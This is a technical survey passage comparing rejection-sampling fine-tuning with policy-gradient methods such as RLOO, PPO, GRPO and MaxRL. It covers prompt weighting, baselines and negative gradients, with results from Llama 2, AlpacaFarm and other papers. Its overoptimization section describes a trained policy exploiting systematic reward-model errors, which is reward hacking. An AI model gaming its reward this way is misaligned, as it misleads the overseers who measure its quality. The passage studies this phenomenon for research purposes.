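### The choice of reinforcement-learning baseline

A weak PPO run makes any simpler method look good. Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, compared RAFT with several policy-gradient methods, including REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO). RLOO samples k answers to each prompt and uses the average score of the other answers as the baseline for each one:

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j.$$

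If four answers score 5, 3, 2 and 2, their advantages are +2.67, 0, −1.33 and −1.33. RAFT would train on the answer that scored 5 and discard the rest. Both methods draw k fresh answers at each step, so they differ mainly in how the update uses the scores.

Ahmadian and colleagues tested the methods on summarizing Reddit posts with Pythia-6.9B, and on Anthropic's dialogues with Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B. GPT-4 compared each model's output with the original answers in the dataset.

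| Method | Dialogue, Llama | Dialogue, Pythia | Summaries, Pythia |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 32.0% | 29.2% | 67.6% |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 55.3% | 37.9% | 70.7% |
| DPO | 61.9% | 39.0% | 66.6% |
| RAFT, k = 2 | 58.4% | 37.7% | 72.1% |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 62.2% | 47.6% | 74.2% |
| RAFT, k = 4 | 63.3% | 42.1% | 73.2% |
| RLOO, k = 4 | 64.1% | 43.7% | 77.9% |

RLOO beat RAFT in every matched comparison. Its average lead was 5.3 points with two samples per prompt and 2.4 with four. Some of the individual differences are probably noise. For instance, RLOO did worse on the Pythia dialogues with four samples than with two, although extra samples should help it.

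RAFT in turn beat PPO everywhere, by 31 points on the Llama dialogues when k was 4. PPO's answers there averaged about 16 tokens, compared with 62 for RAFT, and even plain REINFORCE scored 23 points higher than PPO. Dropping the policy gradient therefore appears to do no harm if PPO is the standard for full reinforcement learning, but it lowers win rates moderately if RLOO is the standard. The win rates do not include the SFT starting models, so they show this loss in points but not as a share of the gain over those models.

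Clipping is unlikely to account for the differences. It affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did not reduce PPO's reward. Removing clipping without a substitute severely hurt performance in Schulman and colleagues' robotics tests, but a language model starts from a much better policy than a randomly initialized robot controller, and the KL penalty was still in place here.

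Ahmadian and colleagues also added random noise to the reward scores. The true reward fell for both methods, but much more for RAFT when the noise was large. RAFT depends entirely on finding the best answer. If two answers differ by 2 points and each score has a normal error with standard deviation 1, RAFT picks the worse answer 8% of the time. With a standard deviation of 3, it does so 32% of the time and trains on that answer at full weight. RLOO's advantages also become noisier, but they are linear in the scores, so errors that average zero leave the expected update unchanged.

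A strong KL penalty caused similar problems for RAFT. With k = 2 and a weak penalty, RAFT and RLOO moved equally far from the reference model, but RLOO earned more reward. With stronger penalties, RAFT earned less reward than RLOO and moved farther from the reference model. RAFT used the penalty only to rank the sampled answers, so the model still received a full SFT update on the top-ranked answer.

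### Overoptimization

Random noise doesn't bias the average score, but a reward model can also have systematic errors, which the model being trained can learn to exploit. These errors don't always make answers worse. Suppose that a score is the sum of an answer's true quality and an independent error, and that both follow bell curves of equal width. Selecting a high-scoring answer then selects equally for quality and for error, so on average quality rises half as fast as the score. For quality to fall, errors have to dominate among the highest scores, for example because the reward model overrates an unusual kind of answer that was rare in its training data.

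In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect with a "gold" reward model standing in for human judgment. The gold model labeled comparisons, and they trained weaker "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimized policies against a proxy and used the gold model to measure true quality. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these curves fitted the gain in gold score:

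$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the size of the proxy and the amount of data it was trained on. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β), and reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd. The gain falls back to zero when the KL reaches four times its value at the peak for best-of-n, and about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning.

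Reinforcement learning used more KL than best-of-n both to improve the policy and to overoptimize it, so policies at equal KL have not necessarily been optimized equally. Best-of-n departs from the reference model only by favoring higher scores. A policy-gradient run makes thousands of small parameter changes, some of which increase the KL by altering wording or habits that don't affect the score. A reinforcement learning policy 10 nats from its starting point may therefore have been optimized less against the reward model than a best-of-n policy at 3 nats.

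The proxy score is a better measure of optimization than KL, because Gao and colleagues found that the relationship between proxy and gold scores was similar for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. Best-of-n therefore has no special protection against a flawed reward model, and its smaller KL doesn't show that it is safe. However, they tested only best-of-n sampling, and a student trained on the samples may generalize the reward model's errors differently.

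At a given KL, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. RFT's lack of a KL penalty would therefore not have been a serious disadvantage in this setup, provided that training stopped in time.

Methods without a separate reward model also overoptimize. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the reinforcement-learning formula to DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's preferences in place of the gold score. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Correcting for answer length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not prevent overoptimization, and may have made it worse.

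### How the stopping point changes the ranking

The two curves can cross because they rise and fall at different speeds. The table applies the formulas with invented constants: α = 1 and β = 0.3 for best-of-n, and α = 0.5 and β = 0.2 for reinforcement learning.

| KL (nats) | Gain from best-of-n | Gain from reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 (n = 4) | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 1.84 (n = 16) | 0.80 | 0.60 |
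| 5.93 (n = 1024) | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 20 | out of reach | 0.90 |
| 60 | out of reach | 0.70 |

With the same algorithms and reward model, the share of reinforcement learning's gain that best-of-n recovers depends on n and on when reinforcement learning stops. Best-of-16 recovers 90% of the gain if reinforcement learning stops at its peak, and 115% if it continues to 60 nats of KL divergence from the initial policy. If the experimenter instead chooses n = 1024 because it gives the highest proxy score, best-of-n recovers 73% of the peak gain. When the two methods are compared at equal KL divergence, best-of-n is ahead at 1.84 nats (n = 16) and behind at 5.93 nats (n = 1024). It would need more than a billion samples to reach 20 nats.

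In AlpacaFarm, PPO's win rate peaked within the first 80 of 390 steps. The win rates of best-of-n sampling and RFT also fell after enough optimization. When Dubois and colleagues replaced the noisy simulated annotators with a single GPT-4 prompt that gave consistent judgments, the decline disappeared and best-of-1024 came out far ahead of PPO, although human judges had ranked PPO higher. A further test of best-of-n sampling showed that random label errors caused most of the decline, and 25% was the lowest error rate tested that produced it.

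RAFT balanced reward and fluency better than PPO only after the average reward passed 1.85, which happened early in training. Below that level PPO could be the better choice, because the first rounds of fine-tuning changed RAFT's model considerably.

Selecting the checkpoint with the highest reward-model score, as Ahmadian and colleagues did, can therefore favor a method that overoptimizes less over one that would have been better if stopped earlier. They note that they did not study overoptimization. A fairer test would have people, or a judge not used in training, rate several checkpoints of each method on one set of prompts, then compare each method's best checkpoint on a second set so that no method benefits from a lucky choice.

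### RFT followed by PPO in Llama 2

Meta trained five successive versions of its Llama 2 chat models with human feedback (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). The early versions used only RFT. After the fourth version, the developers trained the RFT checkpoint further with PPO.

*Llama 2: Open Foundation and Fine-Tuned Chat Models* describes rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) and PPO as differing in breadth and depth. RFT sampled several answers to each prompt, whereas PPO sampled only one but drew it from a more recently updated model. Repeating RFT with each new version of the model reduced the difference in depth.

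With RFT alone, the third version of the models won more than half of its comparisons with ChatGPT on both helpfulness and safety. Meta's own reward models judged those comparisons and may have favored models trained to score well on them. When GPT-4 was the judge, the Llama models had a smaller advantage over ChatGPT, although the final version still won more than 60% of the time.

The sequence of versions is not a controlled ablation, because Meta collected new human preferences every week, more than 1.4 million comparisons in total, and kept improving its reward models. A later version could be better because of PPO, better reward scores or more prompts. PPO also started from an RFT checkpoint, so the comparison measures what PPO adds after RFT, which may be much less than it would add to the SFT model directly.

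The results for the smaller models are even less informative about RFT on a model's own samples, because only the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, generated answers for RFT. The smaller models trained on the answers selected from its output, so they also learned from a stronger model.

In the early rounds of RFT, the third version of the model trained only on samples from the second and became worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems. Touvron and colleagues fixed this by adding the best samples from all earlier versions. A skill that the reward model doesn't reward can fade when each round trains only on samples from the previous one. Older samples help preserve it, even though they come from outdated versions of the model.

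Collecting new preference data also addresses overoptimization more directly than changing the algorithm. Meta collected comparisons of answers from its latest models, so each new reward model was trained on the kinds of answers those models gave. As a check, Touvron and colleagues used a separate reward model trained on public data, and they saw no sign that the scores were drifting away from human preferences. Gulcehre and colleagues also recommend collecting new preference data when ReST takes more than one Grow step.

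### New kinds of prompts and variety of answers

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2024) studied SFT, best-of-n sampling and PPO on summarization and instruction following. PPO generalized better than SFT to new inputs, and its advantage grew as the test prompts became less like the training prompts. It also made the model's answers much less varied. Win rates measured only on familiar kinds of prompts could therefore underestimate PPO's benefit, and an evaluation that uses one answer per prompt would miss the loss of variety.

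It is less clear whether RFT avoids that loss. The proportion of word pairs that were distinct was almost the same in RAFT's test answers (0.258) as in PPO's (0.262). RAFT's answers contained 21% more distinct word pairs in total, but they were also 22% longer. Ahmadian and colleagues likewise found equal proportions for RAFT and RLOO with four samples per prompt, at 0.43, with answers of similar length. These measures pool answers to many prompts, so a model can score well on them even if it gives nearly the same answer every time someone repeats a question.

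Variety also affects the next round of RFT, because best-of-n has little to choose from when the samples are alike. In Llama 2, the best sampling temperature for 10 to 100 answers rose to between 1.2 and 1.3 after training with human feedback. Touvron and colleagues concluded that developers with limited computing power need to readjust the temperature as training proceeds. An RFT baseline that keeps the same temperature in every round may fall behind PPO only because its samples have become too similar.

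## How filtered fine-tuning differs from a policy gradient

When the samples come from the current model and the score is right-or-wrong, RFT on all the correct answers takes the same first step, on average, as REINFORCE. The methods differ in later steps, once the kept answers come from an outdated version of the model. If the developer keeps only some of the correct answers, the methods differ from the first step, because this changes each prompt's weight. Either difference can be mistaken for the effect of removing negative gradients.

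### The first step

For a prompt x, let p be the model's success rate, the total probability it gives to correct answers. Draw N answers from the current model, score each 1 or 0, and take one SFT step on all the correct ones. Divided by N, the average update is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N r_i \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i|x)\right] = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \pi_\theta(y|x)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x) = \sum_{y\ \text{correct}} \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y|x) = \nabla_\theta\, p.$$

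Filtered fine-tuning is REINFORCE with a 0/1 reward and no baseline. REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of a wrong answer by zero, so discarding wrong answers does not change the update.

Filtered fine-tuning matches a policy gradient exactly only if the samples come from the model's own distribution. Sampling at a temperature below 1 breaks the match. Removing duplicate answers, as Chaudhry did, also breaks it, because frequent answers then count no more than rare ones.

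### What a baseline adds

As in the derivation of REINFORCE, subtracting a baseline changes the individual updates but leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because ∇log π averages to zero under the current policy.

Suppose a toy model gives the correct answer, A, with probability 0.2 and two wrong answers, B and C, with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3. Each answer has one adjustable logit, a score that the softmax function turns into a probability. The table gives the update to the three logits for each possible sample.

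| Sampled answer | Chance | Update without a baseline (A, B, C) | Update with a baseline of 0.2 (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, correct | 0.2 | +0.80, −0.50, −0.30 | +0.64, −0.40, −0.24 |
| B, wrong | 0.5 | 0, 0, 0 | +0.04, −0.10, +0.06 |
| C, wrong | 0.3 | 0, 0, 0 | +0.04, +0.10, −0.14 |
| Average | | +0.16, −0.10, −0.06 | +0.16, −0.10, −0.06 |

Training only on correct answers lowers the probability of wrong answers by exactly as much, on average, as training that also penalizes them. But the penalty, which comes from subtracting a baseline from the reward, reduces the total variance of a single-sample update from 0.157 to 0.103, or by about a third.

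In a language model, with its vast number of possible answers, ∇log π is plausibly about as long for right answers as for wrong ones. If so, the average squared length of an update is proportional to p without a baseline and to p(1−p) with a baseline of p. The baseline cuts it by 10% when the model is right 10% of the time and by 90% when it is right 90% of the time, so negative gradients reduce noise most on prompts the model already gets right most of the time. A baseline can also increase noise. In a model with only one right and one wrong answer and p = 0.9, subtracting the baseline makes the variance 64 times larger, because updates on the right answer were already tiny.

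Noise can also change where training ends up. Suppose every answer to a prompt is already correct, half in one phrasing and half in another. The expected gradient is zero, and with a baseline of 1 every actual policy gradient update is zero too. RFT instead makes whichever phrasing came up more often in one batch likelier in the next. Over many small batches, the model can drift to a single phrasing even though the reward doesn't favor it.

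The zero average also means that, at temperature 1, the first step of the control run that trains on randomly chosen answers has no expected effect. Any systematic change in that run must come from later steps on the same data or from how the developer sampled.

### After the first step

RFT normally takes many gradient steps on one set of answers sampled from the reference model. Once the student has moved away from that model, ∇log π no longer averages to zero over these answers, so subtracting a baseline changes the expected update as well as its variance. The baseline term pushes the student away from all of these answers, good or bad.

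An objective that rewards lowering the probability of bad answers can keep improving while the model's performance collapses, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes this as a catastrophic failure and notes that training on positive examples alone avoids it, because the average log-probability of good answers cannot rise above zero. PPO needs clipping partly for this reason, but RFT can work without it.

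Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, explain what RFT optimizes when its samples are stale. They write the expected reward as an average over the reference model's answers and apply the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u to the probability ratio:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\, r\right] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[r\left(1 + \log\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)\right].$$

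With a 0/1 reward, the right-hand side depends on the student only through its average log-probability on the correct answers. SFT on filtered samples therefore maximizes a lower bound on expected reward. At the start of training the ratio is 1, so the two sides are equal and have the same gradient, which is the first-step result again. The bound then loosens as the student moves away from its starting point.

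The derivation requires that the reference model could have produced any answer the student gives. It also requires rewards that are never negative, since multiplying by a negative reward reverses the inequality. The derivation therefore covers RFT but not updates with a baseline.

Qin and Springenberg illustrate the cost with two levers. The left one pays 1 half the time and the right one always pays 1. A reference policy pulls each equally often, so the successful pulls include two right pulls for every left one. SFT on them produces a policy that pulls right two-thirds of the time. Evaluating both sides of the inequality for this problem gives:

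| Chance of pulling right | Expected reward | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (reference) | 0.750 | 0.750 |
| 67% (after SFT) | 0.833 | 0.792 |
| 90% | 0.950 | 0.642 |
| 100% (best) | 1.000 | −∞ |

The best policy never pulls left, so it assigns zero probability to the left pulls that were rewarded by chance and remain in the filtered data. It therefore has the worst bound of any policy. Supervised fine-tuning recovers a third of the available gain.

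Qin and Springenberg attribute this to SFT's inability to learn from failures. But their proposed remedy, importance-weighted SFT, also trains only on successes. It weights each kept answer by the ratio of its probability under a recent copy of the student to its probability under the reference model, which approximates sampling new answers from that copy. Actually drawing new samples also works. Each exact round of expert iteration doubles the odds of pulling right, so two rounds recover 60% of the gain and three recover 78%, without any negative gradient. One round of RFT falls short here because it lacks newer data.

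The same problem arises when a language model has a sloppy method that reaches the right answer half the time and a sound one that always does. The checker passes the sloppy method's correct answers, so the student learns both methods. If each option is either always right or always wrong, the loose bound does no harm at the optimum. For example, on one prompt with an initial success rate of 20%, a perfect student has a success rate of 1, though the bound is only 0.52.

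Qin and Springenberg also used the weighting to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on about 1,000 reasoning examples. The resulting model scored 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, against 56.7% for plain SFT on the same data. The difference is three problems out of 30, and another model wrote the examples, so the experiment provides little evidence about RFT on a model's own samples.

Tighter bounds also have a drawback, because the weights become more variable as the student changes. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) studied a related scheme that weights demonstrations by the probability the student assigns them. On medical questions, this lowered LLaMA-2-7B's average score from 31.4% to 29.2%. Adding a KL penalty raised it to 42.0%.

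### How selection weights the prompts

RFT often keeps one answer per prompt. Suppose the developer draws n answers, picks one of the correct ones at random, and skips the prompt if there are none. The chance of keeping an answer is 1 − (1−p)^n. The kept answer is a random draw from the model's correct answers, for which the average of ∇log π is ∇p/p. The expected first step is therefore

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^n}{p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p.$$

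When n = 1, the factor multiplying ∇p is 1, which gives REINFORCE. As n grows, the factor approaches 1/p, where p is the success rate on a prompt, so the update approaches ∇p/p, the gradient of log p. Selection therefore moves the objective from the average success rate toward the average log success rate, which gives more weight to hard prompts.

GRPO also reweights prompts, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. In a large group that standard deviation is √(p(1−p)), and the subtracted mean has no effect on the expected update, so the factor is 1/√(p(1−p)). Small groups behave differently. The figures for GRPO with 8 answers below come from a formula for finite groups by Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*

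| Success rate p | All correct answers | One correct of 8 | One correct of 64 | Gradient of log p | GRPO, 8 answers | GRPO, large group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 7.7 | 47 | 100 | 2.6 | 10.1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 5.7 | 10.0 | 10 | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Only the ratios within a column matter, since a factor common to all prompts acts like a higher learning rate. Keeping one correct sample out of 8 gives a prompt with a 1% success rate almost four times the weight of one with a 50% rate. GRPO with the same number of samples gives the harder prompt only 1.4 times the weight. Unlike RFT, GRPO also gives extra weight to prompts that the model nearly always gets right.

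The weight of 7.7 at p = 0.01 is an average over groups of eight answers, 92% of which contain no correct answer and contribute nothing. The weight multiplies ∇p, which tends to be small when p is small, so a heavily weighted prompt doesn't necessarily dominate the update.

These weights complicate comparisons. Chaudhry's RFT kept every distinct correct answer, so the weights in its first step were all close to one. Keeping one answer per prompt would have moved weight toward the hard prompts, where RFT trailed GRPO most. ReST-EM's cap of 10 answers per problem falls between these two rules.

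The formula also shows that training on a model's own samples avoids very large factors on the gradient. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) recasts SFT on a demonstration as a policy gradient in which only an exact match earns a reward, multiplied by 1/π. This is the log p case with a single acceptable answer. The model may give that answer an extremely small probability, which makes 1/π extremely large, whereas under RFT the factor can never exceed n.

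### Objectives as transforms of the success rate

Davis and Recht put these methods in one family. Each maximizes the average over prompts of h(p), for some increasing function h, and the prompt weight is the slope of h. For REINFORCE, h is p itself. For GRPO in a large group it is 2 arcsin √p. For filtering it is

$$h_n(p) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{1-(1-p)^k}{k},$$

which adds up the success rates of best-of-1 through best-of-n, each divided by its k. Apart from a constant, h_n approaches log p as n grows. A developer can also target log p exactly by sampling until a fixed number of correct answers turn up, but at a success rate of 1% each one takes 100 samples on average.

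The transforms weight gains in success rate differently. Raising one prompt's success rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising another's from 50% to 51% under REINFORCE, from 50% to about 54% under GRPO's arcsine, and from 50% to 100% under the logarithm, which weights every doubling equally.

The result assumes a 0/1 score, samples from the current model, and weights that depend only on whether an answer is correct and how many others in its group are correct. Under those conditions, the weights affect the expected update only through the difference between the weight a correct answer would get and the weight a wrong one would get, given the same results for the rest of the group. Weights of +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones therefore have the same expected effect as +2 and 0.

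Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transform to plain p. These objectives all rank policies identically when there is only one prompt, and they all have the same optimum, a success rate of 1 on every prompt, when the model is flexible enough. Davis and Recht compare the choice to choosing between two standard loss functions for classification, where the better one varies by task.

But training rarely gets near that optimum, and prompts share parameters, so the path training takes affects the result. In *Beyond Log Likelihood*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compared p with log p as the per-token objective in SFT on fixed data. After training on mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 36.5% with p and 22.7% with log p. The two did about equally well on medical questions, and log p did better on text puzzles unlike anything in the pretraining data. They conclude that log p suits tasks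 on which the model starts out weak. They weight tokens that someone else wrote, and a low probability there may reflect an arbitrary choice of words. A rare correct answer to a hard prompt is better evidence of something worth learning, so their mathematics result doesn't imply that p is the better objective across prompts.

### Maximum likelihood reinforcement learning

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the weighting across prompts directly. Its method, MaxRL, draws N answers and averages ∇log π over the K correct ones. This average has the same expectation as ∇log π for one correct answer picked at random, but less noise. In its plain form, MaxRL is therefore filtered fine-tuning with fresh samples at every step. Increasing N moves its objective from p toward log p, whereas in REINFORCE it only reduces the noise.

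The version used in the experiments does have a negative gradient, because it subtracts the average of ∇log π over all N answers. A correct answer therefore gets a weight of 1/K − 1/N, and a wrong one gets −1/N. This version also skips groups with no correct answer, which changes N to N−1 in the prompt-weight formula.

Within a group, RLOO, GRPO and MaxRL all give each answer a weight proportional to its score minus the group's average. They differ only in how much each prompt counts, because RLOO multiplies these differences by a constant, GRPO divides them by the standard deviation, and MaxRL divides them by the average score.

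The effect was large on a maze task with a million training mazes and a 3-million-parameter model. RLOO with 128 samples per maze did worse than MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16. On grade-school mathematics, a 360-million-parameter model trained on the same problems for up to 50 passes. RLOO and GRPO improved faster at first and peaked after about 10 passes, and MaxRL overtook them after about 30.

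MaxRL matched or beat GRPO in single-attempt accuracy on four benchmarks when Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters were trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems. Its advantage was clearer with repeated attempts, where it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples to reach the same chance of at least one correct answer.

In a separate image-classification test, the correct label was known, so ordinary training could maximize log p exactly. MaxRL came close to the result of ordinary training when it drew enough samples, while REINFORCE made little progress from a low initial success rate.

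Prompt weighting alone can change results substantially, even when every method penalizes wrong answers. A difference in results between RFT and GRPO is therefore weak evidence about the effect of negative gradients unless both methods weight prompts the same way. The theory applies only to 0/1 rewards and samples drawn from the current model, so it doesn't extend to PPO's repeated updates on one batch.

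### Graded scores

Best-of-n selection on a graded score has a similar first step. The best-of-n policy multiplies each answer's probability by nF^(n−1), where F is the fraction of the current model's answers that score lower. For continuous scores, the expected SFT step on the selected answer is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_n}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[n F(y)^{n-1}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\big].$$

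The best-of-n update is REINFORCE with nF^(n−1) as the reward, where F is the probability that the answer beats a fresh sample. For n = 2, the reward is 2F. F has to stay frozen during the step, because if it changed along with the model, the average win rate would always be one half and there would be nothing to improve.

The reward nF^(n−1) averages 1, so 1 is a natural baseline. With this baseline, an answer's advantage is positive if the best-of-n policy makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes it less likely.

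A policy gradient on the raw score would also account for how far apart the scores are. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) extends MaxRL to graded scores in a way that accounts for these gaps. Any threshold turns a graded score into a right-or-wrong one, and the paper's method, TailRL, applies MaxRL's prompt weighting at every threshold between 0 and 1. In practice, TailRL divides one unit of credit at each score level equally among the sampled answers that score above that level.

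Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The table shows each answer's weight under three rules, after subtracting the group's average weight.

| Score | Raw score | TailRL | Best-of-4 selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.275 | −0.175 | −0.25 |
| 0.3 | −0.175 | −0.142 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | +0.025 | −0.042 | −0.25 |
| 0.9 | +0.425 | +0.358 | +0.75 |

TailRL, like best-of-4, gives only the top answer a positive weight, but it distinguishes among the other three. If the top score fell from 0.9 to 0.51, the best-of-4 column would stay the same, but TailRL's weight for that answer would shrink to about +0.07.

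Ramasubramanian and colleagues report that, on a task that involved making programs run faster, GRPO and RLOO collapsed into copying the input. TailRL produced programs that ran 7.7 times as fast when the best of 1,024 attempts was selected.

### GRPO as filtered fine-tuning

Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL in Name Only?* that GRPO, as developers use it on language models, amounts to filtered iterative SFT. They start from the premise that generating text is a very simple decision problem. The state is the text so far, each new token extends it deterministically, and the only reward comes at the end. Generating an answer then resembles making a single choice among a vast number of possible answers.

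The derivation assumes that the reward is 0 or 1, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, there is no KL penalty, and every probability ratio stays within PPO's clipping range. GRPO's objective then splits into a sum over correct answers, all with the same positive weight, and a sum over wrong answers, all with the same negative weight. The gradient of each sum consists of the same ∇log π terms as the SFT gradient.

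The algebra is sound, but the name "SFT" can mislead. The matching version of SFT raises the probability of correct answers and lowers that of wrong ones, so it keeps the negative gradient that RFT drops. It also draws fresh samples throughout training. Unlike GRPO, it does not calculate advantages, but gives correct and wrong answers equal and opposite weights and discards groups that are all correct or all wrong.

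On grade-school mathematics, this simpler method scored within about 2 points of GRPO on six models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On Countdown, a task of combining numbers to reach a target, it scored 37.9% against GRPO's 37.7% with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, but 65.9% against 71.4% with a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Similar scores on the training task don't make the two methods equivalent. The largest difference favored the simpler method and appeared on the harder MATH-500 test, where a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on grade-school problems scored 49.4% with the simpler method and 34.0% with GRPO, below the 40.8% it scored before training.

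Using equal and opposite weights also weights prompts differently from GRPO. For groups of 8, Davis and Recht's formula gives the method with equal and opposite weights a factor of 1.1 on prompts with a success rate of p = 0.01, 2.0 at p = 0.5 and 1.5 at p = 0.9. GRPO's factors are 2.6, 1.9 and 2.3. The simpler method therefore gives very hard prompts about half the weight of medium ones, while GRPO gives very hard prompts more weight than medium ones.

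Samineni and colleagues also attribute GRPO's growing answer lengths to its use of wrong answers. GRPO divides an answer's advantage by its length, so a long wrong answer receives a smaller penalty per token than a short one. On Countdown, wrong answers grew much longer under both GRPO and the simpler method, but not when training used only correct answers. Dropping the wrong answers lowered the score by 12 points for the larger of the two Countdown models and raised it by 6 for the smaller.

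Deleting GRPO's negative weights can shrink the prompt factor. With groups of 8, the factor stays at 2.6 for p = 0.01, but falls from 1.9 to 0.9 for p = 0.5 and from 2.3 to 0.2 for p = 0.9. A matched control would raise the weights of the correct answers to compensate. For example, if 2 of 8 answers are correct, GRPO gives each correct answer +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, while the control would give them +2.11 and 0. With corresponding adjustments for other counts, the expected first step is unchanged. Any remaining difference between the two runs would come from noise, stale samples or repeated steps, which are the only ways negative gradients can matter when answers are scored only as right or wrong.

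## Negative gradients

When answers are scored right or wrong and samples come from the current policy, adding a baseline changes only the noise in the policy gradient. Real training runs reuse samples, take large steps and weight prompts unevenly, so only experiments can show the effect of removing the negative gradient. In published experiments, the effect ranges from almost no loss in performance to total collapse.

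### Where the probability goes

The earlier toy model gives the correct answer A with probability 0.2 and the wrong answers B and C with probabilities 0.5 and 0.3. An upward push on an answer with probability π raises its logit by 1 − π and lowers the logit of each other answer by that other answer's probability. A downward push reverses the signs. The table gives the probabilities and the entropy after one push with a step size of 1. Entropy is the average of −log π, and it is high when a model spreads its probability widely.

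| Update | A (correct) | B (wrong) | C (wrong) | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.300 | 1.03 |
| Push A up | 0.459 | 0.312 | 0.229 | 1.06 |
| Push B down | 0.256 | 0.318 | 0.425 | 1.08 |
| Push C down | 0.201 | 0.677 | 0.122 | 0.84 |

Pushing A up takes probability from both wrong answers, B and C. Pushing B down frees about 0.18 of probability, but more than two-thirds of that goes to C because C started out more likely than A. Pushing C down barely raises A because nearly all of the freed probability goes to B.

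A positive update raises the probability of a particular answer, whereas a negative update lowers the probability of one answer and spreads the difference over the others according to how likely they already were. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive the same pattern for single tokens and conclude that penalizing wrong answers refines a model's existing knowledge. Penalizing wrong answers should work best on a model whose second most likely answer is usually right.

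When a prompt has several good answers, a positive update on one can make the others less likely. If C were a second correct solution, raising A's probability would still lower C's from 0.30 to 0.23, while lowering B's would raise both A's and C's.

The effect on entropy depends on how likely the answer already was. The first push raised the entropy slightly because A was rare. A second push raises A's probability to 0.66 and lowers the entropy to 0.88. Most of the correct answers a model samples are ones it already favors, so training only on correct answers tends to lower entropy. In the extreme case, which researchers call entropy collapse, repeated samples are nearly identical.

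### GRPO without the wrong answers

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared methods with and without negative gradients on mathematics problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, sampling four answers to each of 1,024 problems per round. Their version of RAFT trained only on the correct answers and sampled new ones from the updated model each round. Each round included more than one update, so the later updates used answers from a slightly outdated model. A variant, RAFT++, corrects for this with PPO's probability ratios and clipping, but also trains only on correct answers.

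The table gives average accuracy on three benchmarks, with 16 answers per problem. Xiong and colleagues tuned the settings of every method.

| Method | Qwen | Share of GRPO's gain | Llama | Share of GRPO's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6% | 0% | 13.1% | 0% |
| Iterative DPO | 48.8% | 77% | not reported | |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 88% | 25.9% | 84% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 88% | 26.9% | 90% |
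| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 93% | 24.2% | 73% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 99% | 27.6% | 95% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 100% | 28.4% | 100% |

On Qwen, handling stale samples better (RAFT to RAFT++) added 3.8 points, and the remaining differences between RAFT++ and GRPO added 0.2. On Llama, the figures were 1.7 and 0.8. RAFT's share of the total gain may overstate how well it compares with reinforcement learning, though, because part of a 33-point gain over an untuned base model is probably better formatting, as in Chaudhry's experiment, and imitation can teach that as well as reinforcement learning can.

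RAFT++ needs clipping, and did worse than plain RAFT when it used the probability ratios alone. The ratio multiplies the gradient, so a token that has already become more likely gets a larger update the next time, and RAFT++ has no negative gradients from wrong answers to counteract this. Clipping stops these updates once the token's probability has risen by 20%. Ahmadian and colleagues had found clipping unnecessary, but their policy-gradient methods had negative gradients.

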